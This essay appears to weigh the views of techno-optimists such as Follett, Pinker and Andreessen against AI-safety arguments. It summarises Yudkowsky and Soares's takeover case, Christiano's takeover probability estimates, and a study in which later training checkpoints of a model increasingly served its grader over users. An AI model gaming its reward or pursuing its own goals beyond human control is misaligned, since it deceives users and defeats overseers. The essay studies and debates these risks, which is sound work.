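All five believe that life has improved enormously since the eighteenth century, that human ingenuity caused much of the improvement, and that people underestimate what they lose by doing without a new technology. They also tend to explain fear of technology by something in the people who feel it. An introduction to Pinker's essay in *Possible Minds* (2019) describes him as tracing prophecies of AI doom to psychological biases, much as Follett does with resistance to change.

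| | Main evidence | Politics | Tone towards opponents | AI policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Follett | History and anecdotes, some data | Libertarian | Mild, but suspects bias or self-interest | Avoid overregulation, allow data centres |
| Tupy | Prices, wages and population | Libertarian | Critical of failed forecasts | Economic freedom, no detailed AI plan known |
| Pinker | Psychology and long-run data | Liberal, critical of libertarianism | Courteous to people, scornful of doom scenarios | Regulate, don't ban |
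| Anslow | Newspaper clippings | Unclear | Mocking | Resist panic, no detailed AI plan known |
| Andreessen | Economic theory and assertion | Free-market | Hostile | Markets rather than regulation, no slowing down |

Only Andreessen has a large and obvious financial stake in AI, and only he lists enemies. He says these enemies are bad ideas, not bad people, but he then describes the people who hold those ideas as suffering from resentment and rage. He includes the Sustainable Development Goals, the United Nations targets for 2030, among the labels for a "mass demoralization campaign". The goals include ending extreme poverty and preventing the deaths of small children, and HumanProgress.org often charts trends in both.

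Pinker differs from the others mainly on politics. He argues in *Enlightenment Now* that the facts of progress count against right-wing libertarianism as much as against Marxism, and notes that all rich countries spend heavily on social programmes. A reader can accept every chart on HumanProgress.org, as Pinker largely does, and still favour a large role for the state.

Their most important disagreement about AI is over how powerful it can become. Andreessen expects an "intelligence takeoff", as do many of the people he attacks, but unlike them he thinks it will go well. Pinker doubts that intelligence is a general power that can keep increasing in this way. If he is right, both the worst fears about AI and Andreessen's greatest hopes are exaggerated.

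Follett is closest to her colleague Tupy in her politics and her use of economic history. She is nearer to Andreessen on the power of AI, since she thinks it could raise living standards beyond what people can now imagine. She is not known to have endorsed his *Manifesto*. Andreessen's quotation from Tupy shows that he admires Tupy's work, but it is not evidence that Follett admires Andreessen's.

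## How do Follett and these allies answer effective altruists and AI-safety researchers?

Follett has no known public reply to effective altruists, or to AI-safety researchers on the subject of alignment. In her interview with O'Shaughnessy, published by his company, OSV, she attributes opposition to AI to bias and self-interest and doesn't discuss whether people can control advanced AI systems. She says critics deserve a serious hearing and praises O'Shaughnessy for seeking out views he disagrees with, but the criticism she then discusses is that innovation destroys existing businesses.

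AI-safety researchers make a different complaint, and Follett's account of incumbents fits them badly because many of them work for the companies that build AI. She would have to attribute their fears to bias, and she hasn't explained why their reasons are bad, though her colleagues and allies have tried to.

### Zimet and the monster with a smiley face

Saul Zimet (2026) gives HumanProgress.org's most developed reply in *The AI Debate*, which Doomslayer published on 2 June. The argument is his, not Follett's. He starts from a cartoon that AI researchers began to share in December 2022. It shows a Shoggoth, a monster from H. P. Lovecraft's horror stories, wearing a smiley-face mask. The monster stands for a language model, and the mask stands for reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people score a chatbot's answers and developers train the model to earn better scores. The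 joke is that the training makes the model polite but no less strange underneath.

Scientists in Lovecraft's stories keep discovering things they would have been better off not knowing. Zimet thinks the joke fits more deeply because he sees the same dread of knowledge in Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the founders of alignment research. In 2023 Yudkowsky called for a worldwide halt to large AI training runs and said governments should be willing to bomb a data centre that broke the ban. Zimet calls this an anti-Enlightenment policy and says, admitting some hyperbole, that Yudkowsky would have people flee into what Lovecraft called "a new dark age".

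He also quotes a 1933 essay in which Lovecraft said that machines had left too little work to employ everyone who was able to work. About a quarter of American workers were unemployed that year, so the mistake was easy to make. The example supports Follett's case about jobs, but it has little to do with Yudkowsky's main argument.

Yudkowsky and Nate Soares make that argument in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). Programmers create a modern AI system by adjusting billions of numbers until its outputs score well, not by writing its behaviour line by line, and nobody can work out its goals from those numbers afterwards. In a podcast episode with Soares, *Will AI superintelligence kill us all?*, Greenberg (2025) asks whether anyone can predict the behaviour of something "grown" rather than "crafted". Soares and Yudkowsky think not, because many different goals could produce the same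 good behaviour during training.

Yudkowsky and Soares usually compare AI development to evolution. Evolution favoured people who left descendants, but people ended up wanting sugar and sex, and once they had the means they invented artificial sweeteners and contraception. Yudkowsky and Soares expect AI systems to acquire goals just as far from what their makers intended. Almost any goal is easier to reach with more resources and with nobody able to switch the system off, so a system far more capable than people could take the resources they live on without hating them. The two also argue that the first failure would kill everyone, so nobody could learn from it.

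The weak point in Yudkowsky and Soares's argument is how certain they are. A system whose goals are slightly wrong might still be mostly decent, and companies can test weaker systems before they build stronger ones. If the argument has five steps and each is 80% likely given the ones before it, all five together are only about 33% likely. Yudkowsky and Soares could answer that other routes lead to the same disaster, which would raise that figure. Someone who settled on a one-in-three chance would have good reason to reject the claim in the book's title, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, but also good reason to be very frightened.

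Zimet's comparison doesn't address any of these steps. Lovecraft's narrator is afraid of finding out what is there, but Yudkowsky and Soares object that companies are building something before anyone understands how it works. Yudkowsky also co-founded the Singularity Institute in 2000 to bring about superhuman AI sooner, and only later changed his mind, which would be odd for someone who feared discovery. Zimet's objection to the remedy is stronger. A worldwide ban would stop much useful research, and a government would need much better evidence than Yudkowsky and Soares have before it bombed another country's data centre.

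### Bostrom's urn and Deutsch's reply

Zimet concedes more about the danger than Andreessen does. He calls the disasters AI's critics predict "real possibilities" and says that new knowledge will always carry some chance of mass destruction. For him, the question is whether intelligence is worth the risk, and he approaches it through a disagreement between the philosopher Nick Bostrom and the physicist David Deutsch.

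In "The Vulnerable World Hypothesis" (2019), Bostrom compares human creativity to drawing balls from an urn, where each ball is an idea or invention. Most so far have been white, meaning beneficial, and some have been grey. Nobody has yet drawn a black ball, a technology that "by default destroys the civilization that invents it". His example is a nuclear bomb that anyone could make at home from glass, metal and a battery. Such a bomb is physically impossible, but no one knew that before doing the physics. If the urn holds a black ball and people keep drawing, they will probably draw it eventually.

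Deutsch, whose book *The Beginning of Infinity* O'Shaughnessy praised in his conversation with Follett, replies that every white ball "reduces the number of black balls in the jar". A new virus, for example, is less likely to end civilisation if people already have vaccines. Deutsch also denies that nature would keep people safe if they stopped inventing. A winter night in Oxfordshire could kill a person without clothes or shelter. People survive there because of houses, farms, hospitals and sewers, all of which someone had to invent.

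Neither man gives numbers, but some invented ones make the disagreement clearer. Suppose the first draw carries a 0.1% risk of ending civilisation. The table shows the chance of surviving if the risk then stays the same, or falls or rises by 1% of its value with each draw.

| Risk per draw | After 100 draws | After 1,000 draws | After 10,000 draws |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stays at 0.1% | 90% | 37% | Almost zero |
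| Falls by 1% each time | 94% | 90% | 90% |
| Rises by 1% each time | 84% | Zero | Zero |

If each draw carries a constant 0.1% risk, the chance of surviving *n* draws is 0.999^*n*, which shrinks towards zero. The same is true of any constant risk, however small. If the risk starts at 0.1% but falls by 1% of its current level with each draw, all the future risks add up to only about 0.001 ÷ 0.01, or 10%, so a civilisation could go on inventing forever with a 90% chance of survival. The outcome therefore depends on a 1% change per draw, which is too small for anyone to notice at the time.

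The dispute is therefore about whether a particular invention lowers or raises the risk of later ones. Smoke alarms clearly lower it, but AI could do either, since a system that finds flaws in software can help people repair or exploit them.

Zimet thinks AI would lower the risk of human extinction. He argues that an AI powerful enough to wipe out humanity could probably also protect it from nearly everything else, including asteroids like the one that wiped out about three-quarters of species 66 million years ago. But the AI would do so only if it had the right goals or people could control it, and Yudkowsky and Soares doubt that either would be true.

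Suppose he is right about what happens if AI goes well, and that it moves humanity from the top row of the table to the middle one. Over 1,000 draws, the chance of survival would rise from 37% to 90% if AI itself didn't cause the disaster. Building AI would therefore improve the odds as long as its chance of causing the disaster was below about 59%, since a 41% chance of avoiding that disaster multiplied by 90% is about 37%. That is a very high risk to accept, and the argument for accepting it holds only if the choice is between building AI now and never building it.

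People can also build AI later. In the constant-risk example, ten more draws without AI lower the chance of survival by about one percentage point. If researchers could use that time to cut the risk from AI from 10% to 5%, waiting would be the better choice. Asteroids give little reason to hurry. If one that size arrives about every 66 million years, a ten-year delay adds a risk of about one in seven million. Engineered diseases and nuclear war are better reasons to hurry, because they are much more likely and the danger from them may be growing.

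Zimet concludes that anyone optimistic about human intelligence should be optimistic about artificial intelligence too. He quotes Deutsch's remark that it is "racist" to think AIs more dangerous than humans, which Zimet takes to be partly a joke. But people have been able to live with one another's intelligence partly because they need each other and are roughly equal in strength, so no single genius could overpower everyone else. Pinker's argument that intelligence and motives are independent also counts against Zimet, because if Pinker is right, a system's intelligence is no reason to expect it to be kind.

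### Pinker's quarrel with effective altruism

In a December 2023 Quillette interview, *There’s Nothing Mystical About the Idea that Ideas Change History*, Pinker calls the founding principle of effective altruism "impeccable". He also defends the movement against critics who equate it with Sam Bankman-Fried, the cryptocurrency billionaire who said he was making money to give it away and had just been convicted of fraud.

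Pinker dislikes the direction some effective altruists took later. Marginal Revolution's *Steven Pinker on existential risk* (2023) quotes him as saying that parts of the movement "jumped the shark" when they moved on from malaria to filling the galaxy with uploaded minds. He thinks these people start with a few assumptions and add one doubtful step after another. The post finds him harsh but mostly agrees.

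Pinker mainly criticizes longtermism, the view that improving the very long-run future is among the most important things people can do now. A longtermist who multiplies the size of a benefit by its probability can justify almost anything. For example, a project with a one-in-a-trillion chance of saving ten quadrillion future lives saves 10,000 on average, so it ranks above a project certain to save 9,000 people today. If someone objects that the probability is too high, the longtermist can compensate by assuming a larger future population.

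This objection is strong against some arguments for spending money on remote risks, but much weaker against people who think the risk from AI is large. In his November essay, Pinker reports that Alexander puts the chance of AI wiping out humanity between one in five and one in three. Even a 1% chance of killing eight billion people amounts to 80 million deaths on average, all of people already alive or soon to be born. People can care about those deaths without holding any theory about the distant future. Alexander's estimate may be far too high, but showing that requires an argument about AI rather than about longtermism.

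Pinker also argues that long forecasts multiply uncertainty. If ten things can happen tomorrow, and each can lead to ten more, and each of those to another ten, there are a thousand possible outcomes and no reason to be confident in any one of them. This is a good argument against the detailed story in "AI 2027", in which an AI covers the prairies with factories and then kills people with biological weapons and drones, but not against the general worry that AI will cause a disaster. If 100 of the thousand outcomes end in disaster and all thousand are equally likely, the chance of disaster is 10%, even though each outcome has only a one in a thousand chance.

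Pinker's third objection is to the thought experiment in which someone tells an AI to cure cancer and it does so by killing everyone. He says such a system would be artificially stupid, because intelligence means satisfying many goals at once. This is a fair reply to the thought experiment, since current chatbots already understand that a cancer patient wants to survive the treatment. But Yudkowsky and Soares worry that a system could understand what people want and pursue something else, which is possible if, as Pinker himself argues, intelligence is separate from motives. He answers that a system will pursue whatever goals people program into it, but the problem of alignment is whether present training methods can reliably instill those goals.

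### Baptists, bootleggers and the warnings of 2026

Andreessen is less patient. In *Why AI Will Save the World* (2023), he calls the idea that AI will decide to kill people a "category error", because AI is math and code and will no more come alive than a toaster will. But a machine doesn't have to be alive to pursue a target, as guided missiles show. The humanities scholar Alan Jacobs, who annotated the essay, points out that a few pages earlier Andreessen promised every child an AI tutor that would be "infinitely compassionate".

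He then turns to motives and to his Baptists and bootleggers, a pairing he borrows from the economist Bruce Yandle. He suspects that some of the Baptists, the sincere believers, are really bootleggers too, because universities and charities pay them to be "doomers". Others, he says, help to build AI and express guilt about it in order to sound important, and he compares the AI-risk movement to a Californian cult. (His *Manifesto* later named "existential risk" first among the labels for the supposed campaign against technology, as 404 Media's *Marc Andreesen Manifesto Says AI Regulation Is a Form of Murder* quotes it.)

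The warnings of 2026 are a hard test for this account. In November Paul Christiano gave three lectures in Toronto. He had done much to invent the training method behind the Shoggoth's mask and had just joined OpenAI's board. In *Driverless*, Wells (2026) quotes him as seeing "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next 3 years". By a takeover he means that AI systems would be pursuing their own goals and that a president could no more stop them than one person could stop the American military.

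Christiano puts the chance of an AI takeover in the next year at about 10%. In *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%*, Constantin (2026) also quotes him as saying of the laboratories' work on better algorithms, "I think they should stop that right now." Christiano told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that without a slowdown there is a one-in-three chance of an AI able to overthrow the government within a year. If both figures cover about the same twelve months, they imply a roughly 30% chance that such an AI would take over. These estimates are one expert's judgements, and there is no record of earlier takeovers to check them against.

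In *Paul Christiano*, Patel (2026) reports that Christiano wants a pause until the companies can protect their models and research from theft, because China could otherwise steal a superintelligent system. A bootlegger would hardly ask his own company to stop the work that keeps it ahead. Andreessen could still say that a pause for everyone would preserve OpenAI's lead, or that Christiano is one of those who confess guilt to sound important. But if asking for a pause and refusing one can both be signs of self-interest, Andreessen and Follett can use their theories to dismiss any critic.

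The wishes of ordinary employees are even harder to explain as a plot by company heads. On 28 July, more than 1,100 people who work at AI companies signed an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier", asking the American government to support an international effort on tools to "deliberately pace" automated AI development. Many such employees own shares that would gain from faster progress. Follett might point out that automated AI development would threaten the signatories' jobs, and that is a better explanation than Andreessen's.

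Andreessen's theory fits Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, better. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei proposed that the leading laboratories face mandatory risk assessments, outside testing and on-site evaluators, and that the government have the power to block risky training. A company would also have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. David Sacks, a venture capitalist who advises President Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture", as Axios reported in *AI leaders beg* (2026).

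Sacks's suspicion is reasonable, because large companies can afford assessments and lawyers more easily than small ones, and a firm that helps write the rules may write them to suit itself. Yet Amodei's rules are for frontier laboratories, not start-ups, and the waiting period would fall first on whichever company had the strongest model. Andreessen himself advises watching what such people do rather than what they say. Amodei announced in the same essay that Anthropic had delayed training its next model by at least six weeks, a real but small sacrifice. Andreessen also admits that the Baptists may be right even when bootleggers use them, and the bootleggers may be right too.

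### A test on the systems themselves

Andreessen asks a better question elsewhere in the essay: what is the testable hypothesis, and what would prove it false? Critics of AI had only partial answers in 2023, but they have a better one now.

According to Field (2026) in *'Sock puppets'*, Christiano worried in Toronto that training rewards a model for high scores rather than for helping people, so the model may learn to game the grading. Højmark and colleagues (2026), researchers at Apollo Research and OpenAI, tested something close to this in *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*. They took versions of OpenAI's o3 model from successive stages of a single training run that included no safety training. They taught each version that its grader wanted one thing and its users or developers wanted another, then observed which it did. The later versions did what the grader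 wanted more often.

The result would have counted against Christiano if more training had made no difference, or had moved the models towards the users. Past panics over radio and bicycles rarely offered a test like this, so in that respect the study is more like the chemists' work on CFCs.

A model that tries to please its grader is still a long way from one that takes over the world. The researchers gave the models artificial beliefs, left out the safety training that companies normally add, and studied one run of one model that is now old. The finding still bears on Pinker's assumption that AI systems pursue the goals people give them. OpenAI wanted a helpful model, but the more of this training the model had, the more it favoured the grader over the people it was supposed to help. Good safety training might correct that or only teach the model to hide it better, and this experiment can't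 show which.

### Crawford and Collier

Optimists don't have to oppose safety research. Jason Crawford of the Roots of Progress discussed the subject with Clara Collier, an effective altruist who edits the magazine *Asterisk*, in *The EA-Progress Studies War is Here, and It's a Constructive Dialogue!* in June 2024. Both want better tests of AI models and stronger defences against pandemics, and are excited about a kind of ultraviolet light that kills germs in the air. Collier's friends like it because it might stop an engineered plague, and Crawford's because it might also get rid of the common cold.

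They differ over what to do when nobody knows the odds. Crawford says people in progress studies are more likely to refuse to put a number on the chance of an AI catastrophe, because there are too many unknowns. Collier agrees that such numbers can give a false sense of rigour. But she says people can learn something from today's technology about AI over the next few decades, and that calling the risk unknowable is itself a very strong claim. She seems right, because someone who favours tests but opposes a ban has already roughly judged the danger, even if they don't state it.

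Collier, who is not a longtermist, also defends steering technology so that protective inventions arrive before dangerous ones. Crawford accepts this in principle but asks how anyone can tell which inventions are which. The idea's history gives his doubt some support. Collier mentions that when Bostrom introduced the idea, he thought people might need to build advanced AI faster to protect against self-replicating nanotechnology. That early view was close to Zimet's present one, and Crawford takes it as an example of how hard the future is to predict.

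Crawford calls reducing risk "a crucial aspect of progress". His model is Underwriters Laboratories, which began testing electrical parts and building materials in the late nineteenth century and, he says, played a large part in reducing fires. For AI he wants thorough tests before release, monitoring afterwards, and company plans that tie stronger safeguards to stronger models. He opposes government licences for chips or training runs. He also opposes any new agency that would have to approve models before release, because it might demand proof of safety that nobody could give. Collier is less worried about regulators and cites aviation, but she concedes that fear of nuclear weapons helped to produce bad rules for nuclear power, and that campaigners against AI risk could repeat the mistake.

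The difficulty with Crawford's plan is that an AI company that tests its own model can release it even if it fails. Underwriters Laboratories had the backing of insurers, who paid for fires and could refuse to cover a building with bad wiring, but no insurer could pay for the kind of disaster Christiano describes. Tests before release may also come too late. Christiano told Patel that people might be unable to control a system trained entirely inside a data centre, before any customer had used it. Amodei's proposal to let the government block risky training is meant to address that case, but it would give the government something close to the power Crawford did not want it to have.
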